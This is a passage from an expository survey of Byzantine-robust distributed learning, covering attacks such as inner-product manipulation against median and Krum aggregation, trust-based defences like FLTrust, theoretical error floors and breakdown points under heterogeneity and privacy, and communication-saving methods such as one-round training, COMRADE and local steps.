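With averaging, a single worker with false labels lowered the neural network's accuracy by 17 percentage points. The trimmed mean recovered 13.4 of those points and the median 10.1. For logistic regression, both rules came within about one point of the accuracy without an attack. Yin and colleagues did not run the robust rules without Byzantine workers, so it is unclear how much of the remaining gap comes from the attack and how much from discarding honest values. They also set β exactly equal to α, which a master with only a rough upper bound on f could not do.

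### How a bounded error can still point the wrong way

In these tests the attackers did not look at the honest gradients. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, designed attacks that use them. They observe that a small distance from the true gradient does not ensure progress. When the master takes a small step −ηF, the loss changes by approximately −η⟨∇F(w), F⟩. The inner product ⟨a, b⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and it is positive when the two vectors point less than 90° apart. If the attackers can make ⟨∇F(w), F⟩ negative, the loss goes up, however small the error is. Xie and colleagues call this inner-product manipulation.

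In the smallest example, three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two Byzantine workers send −4 and −2. The median of all five values is −0.1, which came from an honest worker and is only 0.2 from the honest average, but has the wrong sign.

The median returned the lowest honest value here, as it did with the honest values 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and its squared error was again 1.5 times the spread. But those values differed little compared with their average, while the values here lie on both sides of zero. The κ inequality bounds the error relative to the spread, so it does not constrain the output's direction when the spread is large compared with the gradient.

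Krum has a similar weakness, but attackers have to exploit it differently. Krum scores each vector by the sum of its squared distances to its nearest neighbours and picks the vector with the lowest score. Xie and colleagues give an example with six honest values, 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, which average about 0.22, and three Byzantine workers that all send −0.1. Each score counts four neighbours. A Byzantine vector's nearest neighbours are the two other Byzantine vectors, at distance zero, and the honest values 0 and 0.02, so its score is 0.0244. The best honest score is 0.0304, so Krum picks −0.1. Attackers do best against Krum by agreeing with each other and staying close to the honest vectors, whereas against the median they can safely send extreme values as long as these are all on the correct side.

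Xie and colleagues tested this with 25 workers training a neural network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Every Byzantine worker sent −ε times the average of the honest gradients. With 12 Byzantine workers, the median failed at both positive values of ε tested, 0.1 and 10, and training stalled at ε = 0, when the Byzantine workers sent only zeros. With 11 Byzantine workers, Krum failed at ε = 0.1, 0.5 and 1 but withstood ε = 10, because the Byzantine vectors were then so long that they were too far from the honest ones.

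Plain averaging can withstand some of these attacks. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (Li, Ngai and Voigt, 2023) calculates that the attack multiplies the honest average by (m − f(1 + ε))/m, which stays positive as long as ε is below m/f − 1. With 11 Byzantine workers out of 25 and ε = 0.5, averaging still moves in the right direction at about a third of its normal speed, while Krum moves backwards. A robust rule protects against unlimited damage but can be more vulnerable than averaging to small, well-chosen false updates.

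The results do not contradict the earlier experiments. Xie and colleagues suggest that flipped labels probably produced false gradients on both sides of the honest ones, which partly cancelled out in the median. Blanchard and colleagues had tested Krum against attackers that sent the opposite of the gradient scaled to a large length, which Krum rejects.

### The spread of honest vectors decides

The attacks above used 44% or 48% Byzantine workers, close to the maximum. The damage that fewer attackers can do depends on the spread of the honest values. Suppose the honest values follow a normal distribution around the true gradient and all Byzantine workers send very low values. With 12 Byzantine workers out of 25, the median is the lowest of 13 honest values, on average about 1.7 standard deviations below the true gradient. With 5 out of 25, the median is the eighth lowest of 20 honest values,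 only about 0.3 standard deviations below. In either case, halving the standard deviation halves this error.

The danger grows as training progresses, because the gradient shrinks towards zero while the noise from random batches remains. Xie and colleagues prove that when f of the m workers are Byzantine and the honest workers outnumber them by only one, the attackers can make the median point against the true gradient on average once every entry of that gradient is smaller than σ/√(m − f − 1), where σ is the smallest standard deviation of the honest entries. With 25 workers, that is about 0.29σ. A strong attack that is harmless at the start can therefore still stop training before it reaches the best parameters.

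The guarantee that Blanchard and colleagues prove for Krum does not cover this case. It holds only if the true gradient is longer than the typical distance between an honest gradient and the true one, multiplied by a factor that depends on m and f. For m = 100 and f = 10, the factor is about 21. If honest gradients are typically 100 away from the true one, as in the earlier example with a million parameters, the true gradient must be longer than about 2,100. A batch four times as large halves that threshold, but no finite batch makes it zero.

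Heterogeneity is worse, since larger batches do not remove it. It can make a robust rule fail even when every worker is honest. If three honest workers send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0) and the model stops learning, while the average is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). Li and colleagues compared eight aggregation rules under five attacks. Every rule became much less accurate when the workers' data were heterogeneous, and some failed even without Byzantine workers.

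To measure how much damage Byzantine workers can do, Allouah and colleagues trained a network on MNIST with 17 workers, four of them Byzantine, and divided the digits very unevenly among the workers. They tried five attacks, including inner-product manipulation, reversed gradients and copying an honest worker. Without Byzantine workers, averaging reached 98.0% accuracy. The table gives each rule's accuracy under the attack that lowered it most.

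| Rule | Accuracy under its worst attack | The same with nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 70.1% |
| Median | 19.5% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 79.0% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 75.3% |

Krum was no more accurate than random guessing among ten digits. These are best-case figures, because Allouah and colleagues recorded the highest accuracy reached during the 800 rounds.

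The last column shows what happens when the master reduces the spread first. In nearest-neighbour mixing, it replaces each vector with the average of the m − f vectors closest to it, including itself, and then applies the robust rule to the results. Allouah and colleagues prove that this turns a coefficient κ into at most 8f(κ + 1)/(m − f). With one Byzantine worker in 100, Krum's bound drops from 6.1 to about 0.6. But with four in 17, as in the experiment, the bound rises from 8.7 to about 24, even though Krum's accuracy rose from 10% to 70%. The coordinate-wise and geometric medians also have the same bound, yet their accuracies differ by 38 points in the middle column. So κ is useful for proving a limit on how badly a rule can fail, but it is a poor guide to which rule will do best in practice.

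Workers can also reduce the spread themselves by averaging their gradients over many rounds, although some attacks spread their damage over many rounds too.

### Why one half is the limit

All of these rules assume that most workers are honest. Any rule needs this assumption if the master has no information besides the workers' messages.

Suppose half the workers hold data with mean 0, the other half hold data with mean D, and the goal is to estimate the mean of the honest workers' data. Every worker runs the correct program on its data. The first half may be honest and the second half Byzantine, with invented data, or the reverse. The master broadcasts the same starting parameters and receives the same replies in both cases, so its updates are the same in both cases in every round, and it ends with the same estimate w. But the correct answer is 0 in one case and D in the other, so w is wrong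 by at least D/2 in at least one of them. Since the attackers can choose D, the error has no upper limit.

The argument applies to any method, including one that stores every past message. It also applies when all honest data come from a single distribution, because the master does not know which distribution that is. *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* gives a version for general loss functions. If a method guarantees an error of at most ε, a Byzantine worker can copy an honest worker's loss function but shift its minimum by slightly more than 2ε, so that no single answer is accurate enough for both. That proof covers deterministic masters, but randomizing does not help much, since a random choice cannot be right more than half the time in both worlds. If Byzantine workers outnumber honest ones, the surplus Byzantine workers can send zeros in both worlds,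 and the rest of the argument is unchanged.

A similar pair of worlds shows why some error remains even when fewer than half the workers are Byzantine. Let m − f workers send 0 and f workers send 1. If the workers that sent 0 are the honest ones, their spread is zero, so an (f, κ)-robust rule has to return 0. But the honest workers could also be the f that sent 1 together with m − 2f of the others. Their average is then f/(m − f), and the rule, which still returns 0, is off by that amount. Dividing the squared error by the spread gives f/(m − 2f), the last row of the table of bounds. An honest majority keeps the error finite, but the error can be large when the majority is narrow. For m = 100, the ratio is 0.13 with 10 Byzantine workers and 24.5 with 49.

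### A master with its own data

The two worlds are indistinguishable only because all of the master's information comes from the workers. If the master also had even a few trusted data points, it could check which half of the workers sent messages consistent with them. Several methods use trusted data in this way to tolerate a Byzantine majority.

The survey *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) describes an early one, Zeno, in which the master scores each gradient on a small validation set. Zeno still has to know the number of attackers. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, have the master compute an update g₀ of its own from a small clean dataset, which they call the root dataset. The master then takes three steps:

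1. It gives each worker's update gᵢ a trust score sᵢ, equal to the cosine of the angle between gᵢ and g₀, or zero if the cosine is negative.
2. It rescales every update to the length of g₀.
3. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores.

An attacker gains nothing by sending a very long vector, and a vector that points away from g₀ has no influence. Every update with a positive weight is less than 90° from g₀, so their weighted average is too, however many workers are Byzantine. Inner-product manipulation therefore cannot make the average point away from g₀, which the master computes from its own data.

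Cao and colleagues tested this with root datasets of fewer than 100 examples. On one version of MNIST, with 60% of the workers colluding in an attack designed against FLTrust, FLTrust's error rate was 4%, the same as for averaging without an attack. Krum's error rate rose from 10% to 90% under an attack designed against Krum.

More recently, *FedGuard* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports better results than existing defences with 90% Byzantine workers and seven kinds of attack in each round. The master sends a small clean dataset to all workers, which must include it in their training. A poisoned model is usually less confident on those examples than an honest worker's model. Before training begins, the master simulates honest and malicious workers and fits a classifier to tell them apart. Because the master simulates known attacks, the classifier may not recognise a new one. Attackers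 also receive the clean dataset, so they could presumably train on it properly and still corrupt the model's behaviour on other inputs.

These methods replace the assumption of an honest majority with an assumption about the trusted data. FLTrust guarantees agreement with g₀, which is only an estimate of the true gradient. In the earlier example with a standard deviation of 2 per data point, the standard error is 0.2 for a gradient computed from 100 trusted points and about 0.016 for the average from 40 honest workers with 400 points each. Once the true gradient is well below 0.2, the master's own gradient often has the wrong sign, and the master then rejects accurate workers.

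More trusted data would reduce this noise, but it would not correct a bias in the data the master collected. Cao and colleagues found that FLTrust works well only if the root dataset does not differ too much from the overall training data. If the root dataset contains no cases of a rare disease, the only hospital that treats the disease may receive a low trust score for an honest update. *Bant* (2025), which proposes another method based on trusted data, notes that the extensions of Zeno and a related method to heterogeneous data require the master to hold a representative sample of all workers' data. Li and colleagues point out that privacy concerns may rule out such a sample in federated learning. The operator of a data centre can easily set aside trusted data, but it has less reason to expect most of its own machines to be Byzantine.

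## The error that no defence can remove

Yin and colleagues point out that a master that always outputs zero is robust to anything the workers send, but useless. A guarantee of robustness must therefore include a measure of accuracy. When all data come from one distribution, that measure is the distance between the trained parameters and the best parameters for the distribution. Part of this distance is unavoidable, because the data are finite and Byzantine workers can send false gradients that look like random variation among honest ones. If the honest workers' data come from different distributions, the unavoidable error is larger, and more data per worker may not reduce it.

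### The limit when all data come from one distribution

For strongly convex losses, Yin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee an error below the order of

α/√n + 1/√(nm)

however much the machines communicate. "Order" here means that the formula leaves out constant factors and logarithms. If a single data point has standard deviation 1, an average over one worker's n points has standard deviation 1/√n. The first term is the fraction α of that scatter, and it measures how far Byzantine workers can shift the result without being recognisable. The second term is the ordinary sampling error of nm data points, which remains even if every worker is honest.

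The second term is a standard statistical result. For the first, Yin and colleagues construct two situations that the master cannot tell apart. Suppose each worker estimates a mean from n = 10,000 points, so that honest answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation 0.01. The curves for two possible true means 0.0028 apart overlap except for about 11% of their area, and with α = 0.1 the Byzantine workers can fill in exactly that difference. If the lower mean is true, they send values from the range where the upper curve is higher, and if the upper mean is true, they do the reverse. The messages then follow the same distribution in both cases, so the master's estimate is off by at least 0.0014 in one of them. Adding workers would not help, because even infinitely many messages would reveal only this shared distribution.

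With m = 100, n = 10,000 and α = 0.1, both terms of the limit equal 0.001. Using 100 times as many workers, with 10% still Byzantine, would reduce the sum only from 0.002 to 0.0011, while using 100 times as much data per worker would reduce it to 0.0002. In general, the first term is larger when α exceeds 1/√m, and adding workers at the same α then barely helps.

Later papers often quote the limit in squared form. Ghosh and colleagues, for instance, write it as α²/n + 1/(mn), which is 0.000002 in the same example, a smaller number that describes the same accuracy.

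### Which rules reach the limit

Yin and colleagues also prove upper bounds for gradient descent with the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean. The table compares these bounds with the rates of two earlier methods for α = 0.1, omitting constants and the dependence on d.

| Method | Order of the error | m = 100, n = 10,000 | m = 10,000, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit for any method | α/√n + 1/√(nm) | 0.0020 | 0.011 |
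| Trimmed mean, β = α | α/√n + 1/√(nm) | 0.0020 | 0.011 |
| Median | α/√n + 1/√(nm) + 1/n | 0.0021 | 0.021 |
| Geometric median of group averages (Chen and colleagues) | √α/√n + 1/√(nm) | 0.0042 | 0.033 |
| Geometric median of finished models (Feng and colleagues) | 1/√n | 0.0100 | 0.100 |

The median's extra term, 1/n, comes from skewed data. For instance, if data points follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, the average of n points has a median of about 1 − 1/(3n). With n = 100, the median of the workers' averages would be about 0.003 too low even with infinitely many workers, all of them honest. When n is at least of the order of m, the extra term is harmless and the median reaches the limit. That condition fits data centres and groups of hospitals better than it fits millions of phones with little data each.

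The trimmed mean reaches the limit whatever the ratio of n to m, but it needs a stronger assumption than the median, which requires only bounded skewness. The gradient's entries must be sub-exponential, meaning roughly that the probability of extreme values falls at least exponentially with their size. The first term of the trimmed mean's error is β/√n, where β is the fraction trimmed at each end. If 10% of workers are Byzantine, trimming 40% at each end instead of 10% raises that term from 0.001 to 0.004.

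### How the limit depends on the number of parameters

These rates treat the number of parameters d as fixed. When Yin and colleagues include it, the lower limit becomes α/√n + √(d/(nm)), so d affects the sampling error but not the Byzantine term. Their upper bounds are worse. If the gradient noise is Gaussian, independent and equally large in every coordinate, their bound for the median becomes α√(d/n) + d/√(nm), apart from the skewness term. Each of these two terms is √d times the corresponding term in the lower limit.

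Their theorem for the median also requires √(d/m) to be less than one half, and a logarithmic factor makes the condition stricter still. Even without that factor, the digit-reading network with 199,210 parameters would need roughly 800,000 workers or more to meet the condition. The theorem therefore does not cover their experiments with 10 and 40 workers, although the median worked well in them. Their theorem for the trimmed mean has no such condition, but its error bound contains a factor of d.

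Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates*, show that the loss in high dimensions comes partly from the aggregation rules. They assume only that the variance of the gradient is bounded in every direction. The best possible rate under this assumption is √(α/n + d/(mn)), but any protocol that uses the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean or the geometric median has an error of order √(αd/n) in the worst case.

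The limit contains √α rather than α because this assumption allows rare, extreme values. If 1% of honest values lie ten standard deviations above the rest, they move the mean by a tenth of a standard deviation, and the master cannot tell whether those 1% are honest. With α = 0.01, the unavoidable shift is therefore of order √0.01 = 0.1 standard deviations.

Coordinate-wise rules lose the factor √d because they examine each coordinate separately. Suppose a gradient has 10,000 coordinates, each with an honest standard deviation of 1, and Byzantine workers add 1 to every coordinate. No single coordinate looks unusual, but along the diagonal direction, in which all coordinates grow together, the Byzantine vectors lie 100 standard deviations from the honest centre. Zhu and colleagues have the master use methods from high-dimensional statistics that examine the coordinates together. In filtering,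 the master looks for a direction in which the vectors vary more than honest noise can explain, and removes or down-weights the vectors furthest out along it.

If the master averages the vectors in random groups and then filters the group averages, the error comes within a logarithmic factor of the limit. The version of filtering that Zhu and colleagues analyse takes on the order of αm²d³ operations. For 100 workers and the digit network, that is about 8 × 10¹⁸, compared with about 2 × 10⁷ for the median. Zhu and colleagues point to faster algorithms that could bring the number of operations close to the median's without worsening the rate. They do not determine the largest α that the grouped version tolerates.

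### When honest workers' data differ

More data per worker reduces every term so far, but it does not remove heterogeneity. To state a limit for this case, let Fᵢ be worker i's loss and F_H the average loss of the honest workers. The honest workers satisfy (G, B)-gradient dissimilarity if, for all parameters w,

(1/(m − f)) Σ_{i honest} ‖∇Fᵢ(w) − ∇F_H(w)‖² ≤ G² + B²‖∇F_H(w)‖²

The left side is the spread of the honest gradients. At the best parameters ∇F_H is zero, so G alone bounds the disagreement that remains there. B allows additional disagreement far from the best parameters, where ∇F_H is large. In the earlier example, half the workers hold data with mean 4 and half with mean 6. Their gradients, w − 4 and w − 6, are each 1 away from the average at every w, so G = 1 and B = 0.

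Most earlier work on robustness used only the constant G to bound the spread. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) shows that this bound excludes even linear regression. Take a model with one parameter w and the loss ½(xw − y)². One worker holds the data point x = 1, y = 0 and has the gradient w, while another holds x = 0, y = 1 and has the gradient 0. The spread is w²/4, which no constant G² can bound for all w. The average gradient is w/2, and its square equals the spread, so the condition holds with G = 0 and B = 1.

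An algorithm is (f, ε)-resilient if, no matter what f Byzantine workers do, it outputs parameters ŵ whose average loss over the honest workers, F_H(ŵ), is at most ε above the minimum. For neural networks, where finding the minimum may be impossible, papers such as Gupta et al. instead require ‖∇F_H(ŵ)‖² ≤ ε.

Perfect resilience, with ε = 0, is generally impossible because the master cannot tell unusual honest data from lies. No rule can have κ = 0 for the same reason. Suppose the model is to estimate the mean over the honest hospitals, and 90 of 100 hospitals behave as if their data had mean 0, while the other ten behave as if theirs had mean 3.18. If the ten are Byzantine, the right answer is 0. If the ten are honest and ten of the 90 are Byzantine, the right answer is about 0.35. Both cases are consistent with G = 1 and f = 10, so the master's estimate must be off by at least about 0.18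 in one of them, however many rounds it runs and however many patients each hospital has.

This error floor is much higher than the limit for data from one distribution, where the same m and α gave an error of about 0.002 with 10,000 points per worker. The floor would disappear if the master could assume that the honest hospitals were all alike, because the ten would then have to be lying. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, conclude that the error can be bounded only if the differences between honest workers are bounded.

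### The error floor and the breakdown point

Allouah and colleagues prove the general result. For losses with curvature of at least λ, an algorithm can be (f, ε)-resilient only if

α < 1/(2 + B²) and ε ≥ (G²/8λ) · f/(m − (2 + B²)f)

The first condition gives the breakdown point, the Byzantine fraction at which no guarantee is possible. The second gives the error floor. With G = 1, B = 0, λ = 1 and ten Byzantine workers out of 100, the floor is 1/64, the same loss that an error of 0.18 causes in the hospital example. Measured by the squared gradient instead of the loss, the floor is (G²/4) · f/(m − (2 + B²)f).

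| B | Breakdown point | f/(m − (2 + B²)f) at α = 0.1 | The same at α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0.14 | 3 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 0.25 | no guarantee |
| 3 | 1/11 | no guarantee | no guarantee |

Extending the regression example to 99 workers in three groups of 33 shows why B lowers the breakdown point. The first group holds x = 1, y = 0, so its loss is smallest at w = 0. The second holds x = 0, y = 1, so its gradient is always zero. The third holds x = 1, y = D, so its loss is smallest at w = D. If the third group is Byzantine, the best parameter is 0, and if the first group is Byzantine, it is D. Both cases satisfy the dissimilarity condition with B = 1, and D can be arbitrarily large. Two thirds of the workers are honest, but half of those hold no information about w, which leaves 33 honest workers against 33 Byzantine ones. The proof by Allouah and colleagues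 uses the same three groups in general form. A larger B permits a larger group of honest workers whose gradients are nearly zero, so fewer attackers are needed to match the number of remaining honest workers.

G is zero in this example, and training still fails. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2026) describes when G = 0 makes the problem easy. If every honest worker's loss has a single minimum, G = 0 means that they all share it, so attackers who pull toward a different point stand out. The indifferent workers break this condition because every w minimizes their loss. An operator who controls the data can avoid much of the problem by giving the same data to several workers.

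The lower breakdown point helps explain a failure that Allouah and colleagues observed. They trained a linear classifier on handwritten digits with ten honest workers, each holding images of a single digit, and between one and nine Byzantine workers that sent reversed gradients. They tested the trimmed mean, Krum, the median and the geometric median, each with nearest-neighbour mixing. All four failed once more than a quarter of the workers were Byzantine. A breakdown point of one quarter would correspond to B² = 2, but the experiment cannot confirm that value because a better rule might have tolerated more Byzantine workers.

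B is difficult to measure in practice. Allouah and colleagues show that if every honest worker's loss is convex, B² = 2L/λ − 1 is always large enough, where L is the largest curvature of any honest worker's loss. If L is ten times λ, then B² = 19 and the breakdown point is 1/21, or less than 5%. This is a worst-case value for B, so the true breakdown point may be much higher.

### How close known methods come

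Allouah and colleagues also prove that gradient descent with an (f, κ)-robust rule eventually brings the average squared gradient down to κG²/(1 − κB²), provided κB² < 1. They knew of no rule with the smallest possible coefficient, κ = f/(m − 2f), but with such a rule this value would be G² · f/(m − (2 + B²)f), four times the lower bound, and the method would tolerate every α up to the breakdown point.

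The difference can be large. With m = 100, f = 10 and B = 1, the lower bound is 0.036G². The trimmed mean's proven coefficient, 0.84, guarantees only that the error is at most 5.4G², about 150 times the lower bound. Gaucher and colleagues propose a rule related to a classic estimator by the statistician Peter Huber, with a coefficient of 2f/(m − 3f), or 0.29 here. This guarantees an error of at most 0.4G², about 11 times the lower bound. They find it somewhat surprising that gradient descent can match the lower bound up to a constant using only a rule of this kind, because one might expect the master to need a record of which worker sent what. The master does need such a record to achieve the best error when honest workers send noisy gradients from random batches.

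Heterogeneity can also slow training. In the bound for strongly convex losses, the rate of convergence contains the factor 1 − κB², so training takes about twice as many rounds when κB² is one half. Allouah and colleagues also saw a slowdown in experiments, but left open whether it is unavoidable.

### Newer lower bounds

Two recent papers bound the error for a given κ, rather than for the best conceivable method. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, separate the error into a part that more computation removes and a "Byzantine error" that remains. For B = 0, they prove that the gradient norm can remain of order √κ · G. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, extend this to any B with κB² < 1 and show that the squared gradient norm can remain of order κG²/(1 − κB²),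 which matches the upper bound.

Both proofs construct an artificial rule that makes the worst errors κ allows. They show that κ alone cannot justify a better guarantee, but a particular rule may still do better than the guarantee based on its κ. Only the lower bound on the error from Allouah and colleagues applies to every method.

Noisy gradients add a second error. Ruan and colleagues show that if random batches give each worker's gradient a variance of σ², plain SGD can also be left with a squared gradient of order κσ²/(1 − κB²). Momentum, a running average of each worker's past gradients, removes this error but not the one due to heterogeneity. They trained a network on handwritten digits with 17 workers, all honest in these runs. With similar data and one image per batch, robust rules did much worse than averaging until the workers used momentum. With very different data and 64 images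 per batch, a gap remained with or without momentum.

A defence against Byzantine workers can therefore reduce accuracy when there are none. Ruan and colleagues cite a proof that a rule built to withstand f Byzantine workers out of m can have a squared error of at least f/(m − f) times the spread, even when every worker is honest. For a rule that protects against ten attackers among 100 workers, this lower bound is about 0.11 times the spread.

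Robust rules can also lose some of the benefit of having many workers. When all data come from one distribution, the number of gradients each honest worker must compute to reach a point where the gradient has length e includes a term σ²/((m − f)e²), which shrinks as more honest workers join. Shi and colleagues prove that a worst-case robust rule adds a term of order κσ²/e², which does not shrink. With 100 workers, ten of them Byzantine, and the trimmed mean's κ of 0.84, the added term is about 76 times as large as the first, ignoring constant factors.

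Xiang and colleagues add a privacy requirement. Under user-level differential privacy, the models that the master publishes must be almost equally likely if any one honest worker's entire dataset changes, which limits what outsiders can learn about that worker. They prove that the squared gradient can then remain at least of order

αG² + (1 + α) · dG² log(1/q) / (p²(m − f)²)

where p and q are privacy parameters, and smaller values mean stricter privacy. The first term is the familiar cost of Byzantine workers. The second is the cost of privacy, and Byzantine workers increase it through the factor 1 + α and by leaving fewer honest workers to hide among. The amount of data per worker does not appear, because in the worst case all of a worker's data points are copies of one another.

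For the digit network with α = 0.1, p = 0.5 and q = 0.00001, the privacy term is about 0.12G² with 10,000 workers, close to the Byzantine term of 0.1G². With 100 workers, the privacy term exceeds 1,000G². For a small group of hospitals training a model of that size, strict privacy could therefore limit accuracy far more than a few Byzantine members would.

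## What communication costs and how it is cut

The limits on accuracy above hold even if the machines can exchange unlimited messages. In practice, each message has to travel over a network, and *On Biased Compression for Distributed Learning* (Beznosikov, Horváth and colleagues, 2020) describes this communication as typically the bottleneck in training.

### The cost of a training run

If m workers take part in each of T rounds, the totals are

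upload = T × m × (bits in one worker's message)

download = T × m × (bits in the master's broadcast)

The workers upload at the same time, so each waits only for its own message, but the master has to receive all m messages. Thomsen, Taylor and Dieuleveut (2026), in *A Tight Theory of Error Feedback Algorithms in Distributed Optimization*, note that this often makes the upload the main bottleneck.

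Take a model with a billion parameters and a worker that can upload 100 megabits per second.

| Message | Bits | Upload time |
|---|---|---|
| The full gradient, 32 bits per entry | 32 billion | 320 seconds |
| The sign of every entry | 1 billion | 10 seconds |
| 1% of the entries, each with a 30-bit position | 620 million | 6.2 seconds |
| 1% of the entries, at positions already agreed | 320 million | 3.2 seconds |

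A position takes 30 bits because 2³⁰ is just over a billion. The master and a worker don't need to send positions if both generate them from the same random seed. Uploading full gradients for 10,000 rounds would take each worker 37 days, and a master with 100 workers would have to receive 10 gigabits per second.

Yin and colleagues let each machine send one vector of about d numbers per round, so total communication depends only on the number of rounds. For a strongly convex loss with largest curvature L and smallest curvature λ, their methods need about (1 + L/λ) ln R rounds to reduce the initial error by a factor of R, until the error reaches its floor. With R = 1,000, that is about 76 rounds if L is ten times λ, and about 6,900 if L is a thousand times λ.

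### Why workers do not send their data

If the master had all the data, it could use classical robust statistics, such as Huber's M-estimators, which limit the influence of outlying data points. Byzantine workers could then only poison the data. Yin and colleagues rule this out because it would take too much communication. In linear regression, a data point with d inputs is about as long as a gradient, so uploading n = 10,000 points takes about as much communication as 10,000 rounds of gradient descent, when 76 rounds might be enough.

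For neural networks, sending a gradient can take more communication than sending the data. If 100 workers share the 60,000 MNIST training images equally, each holds 600 images of 784 one-byte pixels, or 3.8 million bits. A single gradient of the digit-reading network, which has 199,210 parameters, takes 6.4 million bits. In such cases, privacy is a better reason than bandwidth for keeping the data on the workers.

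### Training in a single round

Yin and colleagues also propose a method that needs only one round of communication. Each honest worker finds the parameters that minimize the loss on its own data and sends them to the master, which takes the coordinate-wise median of the parameters it receives. For quadratic losses, the error is of the same order as that of gradient descent with the median.

The case of one parameter shows why a single round can be enough. If worker i's loss is convex, its gradient at w is negative when w is below ŵᵢ and positive when w is above it. With an odd number of honest workers, the median gradient is therefore zero exactly at the median of the ŵᵢ, so both methods give the same answer, although they can differ when there are several parameters.

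The guarantee also requires that

α + √(log(nmd) / (2m(1 − α))) + C/√n < ½

where C depends on the distribution of the data. With n = 10,000, d = 100 and α = 0.1, the first two terms add up to 0.42 for 100 workers but 0.59 for 40, so the theorem does not cover the smaller group. Apart from C, the number of parameters matters only through a logarithm, whereas the theorem for median gradient descent needs √(d/m) to be below one half. Part of the reason is presumably that, with one round, attackers have no chance to steer the model towards parameters where the data are misleading.

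Yin and colleagues did not prove any result for other losses, but in their test with logistic regression the method recovered about two thirds of the accuracy lost to the attack. Each worker's loss must also have a unique minimum, which in linear regression requires at least as many data points as parameters. A neural network's loss has many equivalent minima, because swapping two hidden units together with their connections leaves the network's output unchanged. The median of two workers' finished networks may therefore combine parameters of unrelated units.

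Averaging finished models also fails to remove bias that the workers' estimates share. Suppose each worker estimates the rate of machine breakdowns from ten exponentially distributed waiting times. Its best estimate is one divided by the mean waiting time, and this estimate is on average 11% too high. Averaging the estimates of more workers does not remove the 11%, whereas averaging gradients leads to the correct rate as the number of workers grows. Zhou, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Communication-efficient Byzantine-robust distributed learning with statistical guarantee*, point out that one-round averaging often does poorly on nonlinear models, and that its error shrinks at the best possible rate only if each worker holds at least about √N of the N data points. With 100 million points, that means about 10,000 per worker.

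Zhou and colleagues use a few rounds instead of one. They give the master data of its own, with loss F₁. In each round the workers send gradients, the master combines them into h with the median or trimmed mean, and then it solves

wₜ₊₁ = argmin over w of F₁(w) − ⟨∇F₁(wₜ) − h, w⟩

The master takes the slope from all workers but the curvature from its own data. Suppose a one-parameter loss has curvature 1 and the master estimates 1.1 from its data. Each round then divides the distance to the minimum by 11, and three rounds divide it by 1,331. If the master's data are unrepresentative, its curvature estimate is less accurate and the method needs more rounds.

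### Newton's method with one message per iteration

Newton's method also uses curvature to save rounds. It multiplies the gradient g by the inverse of the Hessian H, the d × d matrix that describes how the gradient changes as each parameter changes:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − H⁻¹g

On a quadratic loss, one such step reaches the minimum regardless of L/λ. But a Hessian has d² entries, so with 2,000 parameters a worker would send 4 million numbers instead of 2,000. Earlier distributed versions, such as GIANT and DINGO, avoid this by sending two vectors per iteration. In GIANT, workers send their gradients, the master returns the average, and each worker multiplies the average by its own inverse Hessian and sends back the product.

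Ghosh, Maity and Mazumdar (2020), in *Distributed Newton Can Communicate Less and Resist Byzantine Workers*, reduce what each worker sends to one vector. In COMRADE, their method, worker i sends pᵢ = Hᵢ⁻¹gᵢ, computed only from its own data. The master discards the longest fraction β of the vectors and averages the rest. Because β is larger than α, the master always discards at least one honest vector, and no remaining Byzantine vector can be longer than that one.

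COMRADE depends on the workers having similar Hessians. If two workers both have gradient 1 but curvatures 0.9 and 1.1, the average of their steps is 1.01, close to the correct step of 1. With curvatures 0.5 and 1.5, the average is 1.33. The method therefore needs each worker to have a lot of data, and all workers' data to come from the same source.

COMRADE's guarantee covers strongly convex losses. The error falls quadratically far from the minimum, as in Newton's method, then by a constant factor per iteration until it reaches a floor of order 1/√n. Adding workers does not lower this floor, even if all of them are honest. In the earlier example with m = 100 and n = 10,000, the floor is 0.01, compared with 0.002 for the best possible method. COMRADE also tolerates a Byzantine fraction of at most order 1/√(L/λ), which, ignoring constants, is about 0.1 when L/λ is 100 and 0.01 when it is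 10,000. It therefore tolerates the fewest attackers on the problems where gradient descent needs the most rounds. Ghosh, Maity and Mazumdar think a more elaborate filter could relax this limit.

COMRADE was tested with logistic regression on four datasets with 54 to 2,000 features, divided among 20 workers. Without Byzantine workers, its training accuracy was similar to GIANT's. COMRADE still trained successfully when 10%, 15% or 20% of the workers were Byzantine and either trained on flipped labels or sent −0.9 times their own update. GIANT failed under such attacks. With 10% Byzantine workers on one dataset, COMRADE also did better than a version of GIANT that filtered gradients by length.

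The reversed updates test the filter's weak point because they are slightly shorter than honest ones. If all honest updates were equal and four of the 20 workers were Byzantine, the master would discard six honest vectors and keep all four false ones. The average would still point in the right direction, but it would be 46% of its normal length. These models are small, and the Hessian of a large neural network would be far too big for a worker to compute and invert directly.

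### Local steps

For neural networks, the usual way to save rounds is to let each worker take several steps before it replies, as McMahan and colleagues did. Worker i starts from the master's parameters wₜ, takes K steps of SGD on its own data to reach wᵢ, and sends the pseudo-gradient wₜ − wᵢ. The message is as long as a gradient, but the worker sends it only once every K steps. In the example with a billion parameters, 10,000 steps with K = 100 take 100 rounds, which cuts the upload time from 37 days to about nine hours.

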